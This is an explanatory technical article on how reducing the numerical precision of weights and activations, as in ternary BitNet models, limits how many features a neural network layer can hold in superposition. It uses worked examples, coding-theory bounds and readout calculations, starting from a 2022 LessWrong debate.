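# How Weight and Activation Precision Affects Feature Superposition in Neural Networks

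## What superposition and numerical precision are

A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers at every layer, with one number per neuron. A layer often represents more properties of the input, called features, than it has neurons. It can do so because each feature corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns may overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Engineers have been storing the numbers inside networks at lower precision, meaning in fewer bits, to save memory and run models faster. Some language models now have weights that take only the values −1, 0 and +1. Lower precision allows fewer distinct patterns, so a low-bit network may have to represent fewer features or use more neurons to represent the same ones.

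In September 2022, members of the forum LessWrong argued about whether numerical precision affects superposition. On the 17th, a member who posts as Am8ryllis published *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* (2022). The post proposed language models with three-valued weights, most of them zero, and neurons that are either on or off, a form that software could convert into logic gates. Three days earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) had shown that small trained networks store more features than they have neurons. The first critic in the comments seems to have had that paper in mind, and wrote that a more quantized network "will need a lot more neurons" to compete with the best models and would be no easier to interpret.

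Am8ryllis granted that lower precision would probably require somewhat more weights, but did not see how superposition was relevant, since more than n features can fit in n bits as long as they are sparse. Charlie Steiner replied that coarser weights and activations make it harder to fit those features in without interference, which stops a network from adding features together sensibly or separating a state into features. Another commenter guessed that the network would need "maybe 10000x or more" weights and welcomed this, because each weight in a huge network with only a small part active at a time would do fewer things, and people could label it. Am8ryllis answered that the supposed loss of capacity still made no sense, that losing superposition would be welcome if it happened, and that data on the number of neurons might follow in a few months.

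Nobody in the thread offered a calculation or a measurement, and the commenters were counting different things. The first critic counted neurons, Am8ryllis counted bits of activation, and the guess of 10,000 was about weights. The number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, so a network with 10,000 times the weights might be only 100 times as wide.

### Features, directions and interference

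A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a stricter definition and worked with three candidates. Write F for the number of features and d for the width of a layer, meaning its number of neurons. The outputs of those neurons on one input form the activation vector h. In the simplest account, each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, a fixed pattern of activation over the d neurons, and the layer adds up the directions of whatever features are present:

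h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …, with one term for each feature,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and is zero when the feature is absent. The features present on a given input are the active features, and k is their number. Features are sparse when k is far smaller than F. Most text is not French, does not mention a dog and contains no computer code.

Later layers have to recover the feature values. The usual readout for feature i takes a weighted sum of the neurons, using the feature's direction wᵢ as the weights, and then applies a threshold. If the directions have length one, the weighted sum equals xᵢ plus a term xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) for every other active feature j. These extra terms are the interference. They vanish when all directions are at right angles, but a layer of d neurons has room for only d such directions, so some directions must overlap once the number of features F exceeds d.

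The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features in two neurons. The feature directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The threshold is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this example. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, so the readout is exact, and it stays exact at any strength.

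If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 and the absent one reads as zero. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and both neurons sit at zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no features. Sparsity makes this interference tolerable because features rarely overlap. When each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, exactly two appear together on about three inputs in ten thousand, and all three on one in a million.

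The interference in this example occurs even without rounding. For F directions of length one in d neurons, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of F(F − d)/d on the total overlap, which is the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of features. For three features in two neurons the bound is 1.5, and the wheel meets it exactly, with six ordered pairs at 0.25 each. Few-bit weights allow fewer directions, so the best low-bit arrangement can never have less total overlap than the best unrestricted one. How much more it has is an open question.

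Superposition is useful only if the overlapping features can be recovered. Shi and colleagues, following earlier work, say features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder recovers every feature to within a stated error. How many features can be recovered depends heavily on the decoder. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into about 5 numbers and reconstruct them, using artificial data in which they controlled how often each feature appeared. A purely linear network always kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when features were dense. When features were sparse, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complex arrangements.

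### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, without superposition, although people often treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of it. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts on its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. There is still no superposition, because the directions remain at right angles and the readout returns both values exactly, whatever their combination. Rotating back restores the original code.

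Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe models that had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and the training penalty kept them there. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to take part in two feature directions. So a count of clean-looking neurons cannot measure superposition. If a low-bit network had neurons that were easier to label, its feature directions might have moved closer to the neuron axes without overlapping any less.

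### Rounding numbers to a few bits

Quantization means rounding weights or activations to a small set of allowed values, and the bit-width b is the number of bits available for each. Uniform quantization spaces the allowed values evenly. The step size s is the largest absolute value in a vector divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Dividing each entry by s and rounding to the nearest whole number gives a small integer. The computer stores these integers together with s, the scale factor for the whole vector. Multiplying an integer by s gives the rounded value. *BitNet Distillation* (2025) applies this formula to activations at 8 bits, where 2^(b−1) − 1 equals 127.

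Here is the same rule applied to the vector (0.90, −0.42, 0.13, 0.05):

| Bits | Allowed integers | Step size | Rounded vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −127 to 127 | 0.0071 | (0.900, −0.418, 0.128, 0.050) |
| 4 | −7 to 7 | 0.129 | (0.900, −0.386, 0.129, 0) |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.90 | (0.90, 0, 0, 0) |

Rounding moves each entry by at most half a step. At 8 bits, that is less than 0.004. At 2 bits, it is 0.45, which is enough to round every entry except the largest to zero. The largest entry sets the step size for all the others, so one unusually large entry can cause many small ones to round to zero.

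Rounding weights affects features differently from rounding activations. In the simple account above, the layer's weights are the feature directions, so rounding them moves the directions onto a grid in the same way for every input. Rounding activations leaves the directions unchanged but alters the sum h for each input, by an amount that depends on which features are active.

Many models called "1-bit" round their weights and activations very differently. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave their language model BitNet b1.58 three-valued weights but 8-bit activations, so each neuron can still take about 255 values. Am8ryllis wanted on-off activations as well, which requires much more severe rounding.

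The claim that more than n features fit in n bits is about activations, and it is correct as a matter of counting. Eight on-off neurons have 256 possible states. If there are 20 features, each present or absent, and at most two are active at once, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible combinations, so each could have its own state. If three can be active at once, the total rises to 1,351, which takes at least 11 neurons. Shi and colleagues state that, in general, a layer can distinguish no more messages than the number of distinguishable values per neuron raised to the power of the layer's width. Unlimited precision removes this limit. Counting states doesn't show how a network would tell the 211 combinations apart, though a lookup table could do it. Steiner's objection was about whether features can still be added together and then separated, and having enough states does not guarantee that.

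### Ternary weights and how networks train with them

Binary weights take the values −1 and +1. Ternary weights add zero, and since a choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, engineers call them 1.58-bit weights. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, writes out the two rules that matter most here. The original BitNet, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *BitNet*, subtracts the average weight from every weight in a matrix and keeps only the sign. BitNet b1.58 works as follows:

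γ = the average of |W| over all weights in the matrix

ternary W = W / (γ + ε), rounded to the nearest whole number and then clipped to lie between −1 and +1

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In effect, a weight smaller in size than half the average becomes 0, and any larger weight becomes −1 or +1 according to its sign. Multiplying by γ then restores the overall scale. If the vector from the table is used as a set of weights, γ is 0.375 and the ternary version is (1, −1, 0, 0). The 2-bit rule that scales by the maximum kept only the first entry. The ternary rule also keeps the second, but makes the two equal in size.

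A weight of zero lets a neuron ignore an input. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, reports the BitNet b1.58 team's view that this "feature filtering" is why ternary models do better than binary ones. The survey also describes binary models that learn a separate scale factor for each column of a weight matrix, whereas BitNet uses one for the whole matrix. A model described as having "one bit per weight" can therefore still have some high-precision parameters. BitNet also keeps its input and output embeddings, the layers that translate between words and vectors, at higher precision.

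The BitNet b1.58 rule rounds the six weights of the three-spoked wheel according to their average magnitude, which is 0.62. Weights with a magnitude above half that, 0.31, become ±1, so the directions become (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), ignoring the scale. Two of the angles are now 135 degrees and the third is 90. If the readout also uses these rounded directions, a single active feature still produces a signal only on its own readout. The second and third features no longer interfere with each other because they are at right angles. But when the first feature appears with either of the others, its weighted sum is zero and it disappears, whereas before rounding it came through at half strength.

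Rounding also fixes the worst failure of the original code. With all three features active, the neuron values are now (−1, 0), which differ from those for the empty input. All eight combinations of present and absent features now produce different neuron values, so a suitable decoder could in principle recover every one. The ternary code therefore stores more information about these on-off features than the original, even though the simple readout misses some features it previously detected. This two-neuron example proves nothing about large layers, but it shows that rounding can harm readout without harming storage.

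That example rounded a finished set of weights, which is called post-training quantization. Am8ryllis described it in the thread as the usual practice and warned that, if done naively, it "tends to cause a big drop in accuracy". In quantization-aware training, the network instead learns with the rounding in place. In the BitNet b1.58 version, as *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (2024) describes it, the network uses weights rounded to −1, 0 or 1 each time it processes data during training. Post-training quantization disturbs an arrangement of features that suited high precision, whereas training with rounding can search for an arrangement that suits the grid. In the ternary wheel, for instance, it could put the two features that most often occur together at a right angle. Damage from post-training rounding is therefore weak evidence about how many features a low-bit network could hold if it were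 trained with rounding.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if the weight moved a little. With rounding, a small change in the underlying number usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the computed slope is zero and learning stalls. The standard remedy, which Li and *BitNet Distillation* both describe, is the straight-through estimator. Training keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. The network computes its output with the rounded weights, but the algorithm calculates corrections as if rounding had changed nothing and applies them to the copy, where small corrections accumulate. For example, with γ at 0.375, a copy at 0.13 rounds to zero. The rounded weight changes to +1 only once corrections have pushed the copy past about 0.19.

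The estimated gradient is wrong, but it works well enough to train large models. Because of this error, a low-bit network that represents few features may have failed to find a good arrangement that exists. Li could not train a small binary transformer once its embedding layers were also binary, and such a failure could come from the training method as easily as from too little capacity.

### Storing, computing and reading

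Since people cannot read a network in superposition one neuron at a time, they try to estimate its feature directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes large numbers, so only a few are nonzero on any input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on the method, notes that enforcing sparsity always makes the rebuilding lossy. Shi and colleagues add that an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones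 on several tests. If an autoencoder's scores change after a model is rounded, the cause may be the model's features or the autoencoder.

The LessWrong thread conflated three questions that need separate evidence. One is how many features a layer of d neurons can store at a given bit-width if a specified readout must recover them when k are active. Am8ryllis's argument about n bits and most of Steiner's reply are about this question.

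Computing with features requires more of a layer than storing them, because it has to use low-bit weights to produce new features from old ones, for example "French and about cooking" from "French" and "about cooking". Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can carry out simple computations on features in superposition. Shi and colleagues also report a theoretical result that a network able to compute every task in certain families needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. A low-bit code with ample room for features could still be poor for computation, and the first critic's prediction about matching the best models depends on computation at least as much as on storage.

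A person's understanding of the network is also different from the readout a later layer performs. The first critic and the commenter who guessed at 10,000 times as many weights both expected a much larger network. One thought it would be no easier to understand, and the other thought each weight would do so little that a label could describe what it did.

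## How many feature directions fit when weights have few bits

Steiner objected on LessWrong that coarse weights make it harder to fit features into a layer without interference. There are fairly complete mathematical answers for the directions alone, leaving aside what happens when several features are active. In a layer of a thousand neurons, weights of −1 and +1 allow almost as many well-separated directions as weights of unlimited precision. With only two or three neurons, they allow far fewer, and some arrangements that small networks learn at full precision become impossible.

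### Random sign vectors

A sign vector assigns −1 or +1 to each of d neurons. Its length is √d, so dividing it by √d gives a direction of length one. The overlap, or dot product, between two such directions is the fraction of neurons where their signs agree minus the fraction where they differ. If a fair coin toss decides every sign, each neuron adds +1/d or −1/d to the overlap with equal probability. The overlap then has mean zero and variance d × (1/d)² = 1/d, so its typical size is about 1/√d. With 1,000 neurons that is about 0.03, which puts the two directions within two degrees of a right angle.

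Random real-valued directions overlap by the same amount. The squared overlaps between a direction of length one and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is no more likely to lie near one axis than another, so its average squared overlap with each is 1/d. The field of hyperdimensional computing depends on this overlap being small. According to *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024), it represents each item, such as a word or a pixel, by a random vector of typically 1,000 to 10,000 entries, and random sign vectors of that length are very likely to be nearly perpendicular.

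In a large set, some pairs will overlap by much more than the typical amount. Suppose every overlap has to stay below a limit ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent terms lands far from its expected value. For one pair of random sign vectors it gives

chance that the overlap reaches ε in size ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

The union bound extends this to the whole set: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. F vectors form fewer than F²/2 pairs, so

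chance that any pair reaches ε ≤ F² exp(−dε²/2)

If F is below exp(dε²/4), the right-hand side is less than 1, so some draw must succeed and a set of that size exists. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the exponent is 1,000 × 0.04 / 4 = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. A thousand neurons with one-bit weights can therefore fit at least 22,000 directions with every overlap below 0.2. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, derive the same bound and show that nearly the same bound holds for real-valued vectors with Gaussian entries.

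Solving for the width gives d = 4 ln F / ε². At ε = 0.2, doubling the number of features takes about 69 more neurons, however many features there were before. Halving the permitted overlap quadruples the required width. The vectors do not have to be independent. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) obtains the same relation from a set with very little randomness. In the example above, 14 random sign vectors would be enough, because multiplying them together entry by entry in every combination produces 16,384 directions.

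The figure of 22,000 is a loose lower bound. Suppose someone picks sign vectors one at a time, and each pick rules out every vector whose overlap with it is at least 0.2 in magnitude, meaning that the two agree on at least 600 of the 1,000 neurons or on at most 400. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives a result that lopsided about once in 3.7 billion attempts, so each pick rules out about one in 3.7 billion of all sign vectors. At least about 3.7 billion vectors can therefore be picked before none are left.

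With real-valued directions, the same procedure guarantees about 5.8 billion. Sign vectors can match that with roughly 2% more neurons. If the limit is loosened to allow overlaps up to 0.5, they need about 10% more neurons to match the real-valued guarantee. These percentages are only a guide, because the true maximum is larger than the guarantee in both cases. They are still far smaller than the hundredfold increase in width that the LessWrong guess about weights would imply.

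### The Welch bound and the codes that reach it

Dividing the earlier lower bound on total squared overlap, F(F − d)/d, by the F(F − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average squared overlap at any precision. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average:

largest overlap ≥ √((F − d) / (d(F − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which approaches 1/√d as F grows. Once a layer has many times more features than neurons, some pair of feature directions must overlap about as much as two random directions typically do.

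Even with unlimited precision, directions cannot always reach the bound. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, show that real-valued directions can reach it only if all their overlaps are equal in size and F is at most d(d + 1)/2. For some values of F within this limit, no set of directions reaches the bound. For example, the bound for five directions in three dimensions is 0.41, but the best arrangement has overlaps of 0.45.

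Some sign codes reach the bound exactly. *Kirkman Equiangular Tight Frames and Codes* (Jasper, Mixon and Fickus, 2013) constructs 16 sign vectors in six dimensions whose overlaps are all 1/3 in size, which equals the Welch bound. This code belongs to an infinite family in which each code has four times as many vectors as the one before. Another code in the family has 1,024 sign vectors in 496 dimensions, with overlaps of size 1/31. Apart from the smallest ones, these codes have only about twice as many directions as neurons.

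Kerdock codes, which are error-correcting codes, hold far more directions and exist for widths such as 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), a code of length d contains d² sign vectors, and any two of them differ on half their entries, on (d ± √d)/2 of them, or on all of them. Their overlaps are therefore 0, ±1/√d or −1. Keeping one vector from each opposite pair leaves d²/2 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/√d in magnitude.

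| Sign code | Neurons | Directions | Largest overlap | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal overlaps | 6 | 16 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Equal overlaps | 496 | 1,024 | 0.0323 | 0.0323 |
| Kerdock | 1,024 | 524,288 | 0.03125 | 0.03122 |
| Random, from the union bound | 1,000 | 22,026 | below 0.2 | 0.0309 |

Extra precision could hardly improve on the Kerdock code. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) describes the code's directions as d/2 sets of d perpendicular vectors, where vectors from different sets always overlap by 1/√d. Real space has room for at most d/2 + 1 such sets. If a rotation lines up one set of a full collection with the neuron axes, every vector in the other sets overlaps each axis by 1/√d, so its entries are all ±1/√d and it is a sign vector. The Kerdock code is missing only the set of neuron axes, and ternary weights can represent both those axes and the sign vectors.

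People built these codes with algebra, and it is not obvious how a network trained by gradient descent would find them. The average squared overlap between random directions is near the minimum, although their worst pair is well above it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured how far the average lies above its minimum under the best linear readout. Random real-valued codes came within 0.05% of the minimum. Forty sets of directions from released models, 24 of them sparse-autoencoder dictionaries, were between 0.5% and 20% above it.

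Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialized model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the trained models' excess over it reflected what they had learned. A low-bit network whose directions lie close to the minimum may therefore not have learned an efficient arrangement. The trained directions were also less evenly spread than random ones, which suggests that a shortage of room was not the main influence on their arrangement.

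### Layers of two or three neurons

A layer of d neurons has only 2^d sign vectors, and for small d this is a severe limit. Two neurons have four, pointing to the corners of a square. Ternary vectors add the four directions along the axes, which makes eight, spaced 45 degrees apart. (Opposite directions count separately here, because a ReLU readout can distinguish them.)

Ternary weights cannot form a regular pentagon, which needs 72 degrees between neighbors. Any five of the eight ternary directions include neighbors only 45 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.71, compared with 0.31 in a regular pentagon. The total squared overlap rises only from 7.5 to 8, so an average would hide the problem. Three bits nearly solve it by allowing whole numbers from −3 to 3. The vectors (3, 0), (1, 3), (−3, 2), (−3, −2) and (1, −3) then form a slightly irregular pentagon, with neighbors 67 to 75 degrees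 apart and overlapping by at most 0.38.

The pentagon matters because trained networks have produced it. Shi and colleagues list the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. Few-bit weights affect these shapes very differently:

- **Opposite pairs** fit exactly.
- **Triangles** do not fit in two neurons, since no two ternary directions are 120 degrees apart.
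- **Tetrahedra**, with four features in three neurons, fit exactly even with one-bit weights. The vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) all overlap by −1/3, which meets the Welch bound.
- **Square antiprisms**, with eight features in three neurons, are cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Sign vectors allow only the untwisted cube, where neighbors overlap by 0.33 instead of the 0.26 that the best antiprism achieves.

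These limits could also matter in wide layers. Several of the shapes in the toy networks sat in blocks of only a few dimensions, at right angles to one another. If a block used just two neurons, ternary weights would rule out a triangle or pentagon there, however wide the rest of the layer was. The network would have to spread those features over more neurons, where more directions are available.

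### Ternary directions have unequal lengths

Random ternary vectors are typically as close to orthogonal as random sign vectors. Suppose two features use w₁ and w₂ of the d neurons, so their vectors have w₁ and w₂ nonzero entries and lengths √w₁ and √w₂. They share about w₁w₂/d neurons, where the signs agree or differ at random, so their dot product typically has magnitude √(w₁w₂/d). Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine similarity of magnitude 1/√d, the same as for sign vectors.

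Differences in length can make features with shorter directions more vulnerable to interference. With one scale factor for the whole matrix, as in BitNet b1.58, a direction with 400 nonzero weights is twice as long as one with 100. If both features are active at strength 1 and each readout uses the feature's own direction, the first produces a signal of 400 and the second a signal of 100. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each also adds about 6 units of interference to the other's readout, which is 1.6% of the longer feature's signal and 6% of the shorter one's.

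A full-precision network can lengthen a feature's vector without changing its direction. To do the same, a ternary network with a single scale factor has to change which weights are zero, which also changes the vector's direction. Giving each feature its own scale factor removes this constraint but requires storing one high-precision number per feature.

### Sparse directions made of zeros and ones

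Am8ryllis wanted most weights to be zero. In the simplest code of this kind, each feature has a weight of 1 on w neurons and 0 on the rest. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, give the number of possible patterns as the number of ways to choose w neurons out of d, which is about 3 × 10⁴¹ for 20 out of 1,000. Most of these patterns differ from some others in only a few neurons, so the count greatly overstates how many are well separated.

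If each feature's neurons are chosen at random, two features share about w²/d neurons on average, because each neuron of one belongs to the other with probability w/d. With d = 1,000 and w = 20, the average is 0.4, and about two pairs in three share none. Each direction has length √20, so the overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by 20, or 0.02 on average. That is less than the typical 0.03 for sign vectors, but sparse overlaps are never negative, and large ones are much more common. About one pair in 2,200 shares four or more neurons, which gives an overlap of at least 0.2, compared with one pair in 3.7 billion for sign vectors.

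Careful design avoids pairs of directions that overlap too much. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (2012) uses a construction based on Reed–Solomon codes, which Kautz and Singleton had earlier applied to group testing. For example, 940 neurons can be divided into 20 blocks of 47. Each feature corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most 3, computed modulo 47. Its values at 20 points select one neuron in each block. Two different polynomials agree at no more than three points, so two features share at most three neurons and overlap by at most 0.15. The 47⁴ polynomials give about 4.9 million directions.

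No design with 20 ones in 1,000 neurons can do much better. If no two features share four neurons, each group of four neurons can belong to only one feature. There are about 41 billion such groups and each feature uses 4,845 of them, so at most 8.5 million features fit. At the same limit of 0.2, more than 400 times as many sign vectors are guaranteed to fit. Sparse on-off weights therefore reduce the number of directions, though 8.5 million is still 8,500 per neuron.

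*Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps* (2012) proves a minimum number of nonzero entries for codes with small overlaps. This minimum holds even if weights can be negative, which lets positive and negative products cancel. Restoring negative weights therefore cannot make codes sparser in the range where codes such as the Reed–Solomon one already match the minimum.

### Rounding an existing dictionary to signs

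The codes above were designed or drawn at low precision from the start. Post-training quantization starts instead from real-valued directions. If the entries of two directions resemble random draws from a bell curve, a simple formula gives the effect of keeping only their signs. When the original overlap is ρ, the expected overlap after rounding is

(2/π) arcsin ρ

This is the arcsine law, which can be derived from the angle between the two directions, θ degrees. Their entries on one neuron behave like the projections of two arrows, θ degrees apart, onto a randomly oriented line. These projections have opposite signs with probability θ/180. The expected overlap is the probability that the signs agree minus the probability that they differ, or 1 − 2θ/180, which equals (2/π) arcsin ρ.

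Rounding to signs moves directions apart on average, reducing an overlap of 0.1 to 0.06, 0.5 to 0.33 and 0.9 to 0.71. Individual pairs scatter around these averages. Two random directions that start exactly perpendicular typically have an overlap of about 0.77/√d after rounding, or 0.024 with d = 1,000 neurons, so a set of perfectly perpendicular directions acquires some interference. In a dictionary of independent random directions, the shrinkage and the scatter cancel, and the average squared overlap stays at 1/d.

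In a wide layer, rounding a random vector to its signs turns it by about 37 degrees. That is a large change, but *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (2017) points out that it is small compared with the angle between two random vectors, which is almost always close to 90 degrees. The rounded vector therefore stays much closer to its original than to any unrelated direction. In low dimensions, an unrelated vector may be as close to the original as the rounded version is. In the paper's binary image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the angles between the real-valued and binary weights closely matched the theory for random vectors.

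The arcsine law fails when a few large entries dominate a direction. For example, (9, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1, 1) have an overlap of 0.24. The law predicts an overlap of 0.15 after each weight is rounded to its sign, but both vectors become (1, 1, 1, 1), so the two features are indistinguishable. The BitNet b1.58 rule keeps them separate. It divides each weight by the average magnitude, here 3, and rounds the result to the nearest of -1, 0 and 1. This gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which are perpendicular.

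*G-Net* (2025) proves a version of the law for vectors mixed by random sign vectors before rounding. Its error term grows as the original directions concentrate on fewer entries. The constant in that term, 264, is too large for the bound to be useful at a width of 1,000, but the dependence on concentration agrees with the example.

### Why separated directions are not enough

The number of directions that fit is a poor guide to how many features a layer can represent at once. Thomas and colleagues prove that a weighted sum and a threshold correctly identify any s active on-off features if every overlap is below 1/(2s). This guarantees only two active features for the 22,000 random directions with overlaps below 0.2, and 15 for the Kerdock code in 1,024 neurons. These figures are minimums, because typical combinations can be much easier to read than the worst ones.

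In some cases no readout can succeed at any precision, such as when all three features of the wheel are active at equal strength. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that unequal strengths can also be ambiguous. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, dark red (one-third red alone) produces the same two activations as salmon (full red with two-thirds each of green and blue). The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colors can be present.

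The best-separated sign codes have the same weakness. No 16 directions in six dimensions can be better separated than the 16 vectors Jasper and colleagues describe, but they note that four of these vectors are linearly dependent. Up to the order of the neurons and the choice of signs, one of the four has +1 on every neuron. If the six neurons are split into three pairs, each of the other vectors has +1 on one pair and −1 on the other two pairs. Every neuron then gets +1 from two vectors and −1 from two, so if all four features are active at equal strength, every neuron is at zero, as it would be with no features active.

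## Reading several active features from rounded activations

The codes in the previous section used limited-precision weights but exact activations. If each activation has only b bits, the counting limit from the first section gives a layer of d neurons 2^(db) states, enough for a small layer to distinguish many combinations of features. Suppose k = 20 of F = 100,000 features are active at a time. Identifying one feature takes 16.6 bits, so listing 20 in order takes 332. Ignoring the order saves log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits, which leaves about 271. By this count, 272 one-bit neurons, 68 four-bit neurons or 34 eight-bit neurons are enough. If each active feature can also have one of eight strengths, the total rises by 60 bits.

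The usual readout needs many more neurons because of interference. For random sign vectors in this example, it needs about 1,800 neurons with exact activations and about 2,800 with one-bit activations.

### Weighted sums of exact and one-bit activations

Suppose each feature has a random sign vector as its direction and every active feature has strength 1. The layer adds the k active vectors, so each neuron holds a sum of k random signs. The readout for feature i multiplies each activation by the matching sign of feature i and adds up the results. If feature i is active, its own vector contributes exactly d to this score. Each other active feature typically contributes about √d in size, and all of them together about √(dk). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about

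√(d/k)

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, derive the same ratio for random codes in general. When many vectors are added, the ratio doesn't depend on how their entries are distributed, so real-valued weights have no advantage over one-bit weights as long as the sums stay exact. Setting some weights to zero doesn't change the ratio either, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together.

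In the example, any of the 99,980 absent features could cross the threshold by chance. To average 0.1 false detections per input, each can cross it on only about one input in a million, so the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above zero. If the threshold is halfway to the signal, the signal must be 9.5 standard deviations, which requires d = 9.5² × 20, or about 1,800 neurons. Raising the threshold above the halfway point would reduce this to about 1,100, but the readout would then miss an active feature on roughly one input in ten.

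*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for random real-valued directions. The required width grows with k log F. Without noise, the formula gives about 2,300 neurons for a 90% chance that every feature can be read to within 0.5. The same inequality holds for random sign vectors.

The guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen without regard to their directions, so some sets will still fail. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies the stricter requirement that one linear readout work for every possible set. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, the width must then grow almost as fast as k². In the example, the pairwise-overlap guarantee from the previous section would take about 74,000 random sign neurons, almost as many as there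 are features, though better designs may need fewer.

Now suppose each neuron keeps only the sign of its sum. Feature i can change that sign only where the other active features nearly cancel. If k is odd, the other k − 1 signs split evenly with a probability of about √(2/(πk)), and feature i then decides the result. At every other neuron the sign is as likely to disagree with feature i as to agree with it. An active feature's score therefore averages d√(2/(πk)), while the score of an absent feature is a sum of d random signs, with a typical size of √d. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

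√(2d/(πk))

To match the ratio for exact sums, the layer needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many neurons. In the example that is about 2,840.

*Commentaries on "Learning Sensorimotor Control with Neuromorphic Sensors"* (Kleyko, Gayler and Osipov, 2020) gives the exact expected distance between a binary vector and a majority vote that includes it, and plots it with simulations of up to 51 vectors. For 21 vectors, the formula implies an overlap of 0.176, compared with 0.174 from the approximation. An even number of vectors can produce ties, and breaking them at random has the same effect as adding one more random vector. The overlap for 20 active features is therefore also 0.176, which gives about 2,900 neurons.

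If the layers on both sides of a weight matrix widen by this factor, the matrix grows about 2.5 times. That is far less than the 10,000-fold guess on LessWrong, but this calculation covers only the storage of features.

### Two or more bits per neuron

When many features are active, the neurons' sums approximately follow a bell curve. Any rounding method then multiplies the required number of neurons by 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a neuron's exact sum and its rounded value. If only the signs are kept, ρ² is 2/π, so the factor is again π/2, or about 1.57.

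With more bits, the result depends on where the allowed values lie. Lloyd and Max found the best placement for a given number of values. With that placement, the average squared rounding error for a normal distribution with variance 1 is 0.363 at one bit, 0.118 at two, 0.035 at three and 0.0095 at four, and ρ² is 1 minus the error. The table applies the rule to the example.

| Activation | Neurons relative to exact sums | Neurons in the example | Total activation bits |
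|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1,810 | – |
| 4 bits | 1.01 | 1,830 | 7,300 |
| 3 bits | 1.04 | 1,870 | 5,600 |
| 2 bits | 1.13 | 2,050 | 4,100 |
| Three values | 1.23 | 2,230 | 3,500 |
| 1 bit | 1.57 | 2,840 | 2,840 |

These factors come from calculations for random codes with equally strong features and well-chosen levels, not from measurements on trained networks. Rounding does little harm here because interference already makes each activation noisy. With 20 active features, a neuron's sum varies by about 4.5 around zero, while any one feature shifts it by only 1. A rounding error well below 4.5 adds little to the noise that the readout must already average out over many neurons.

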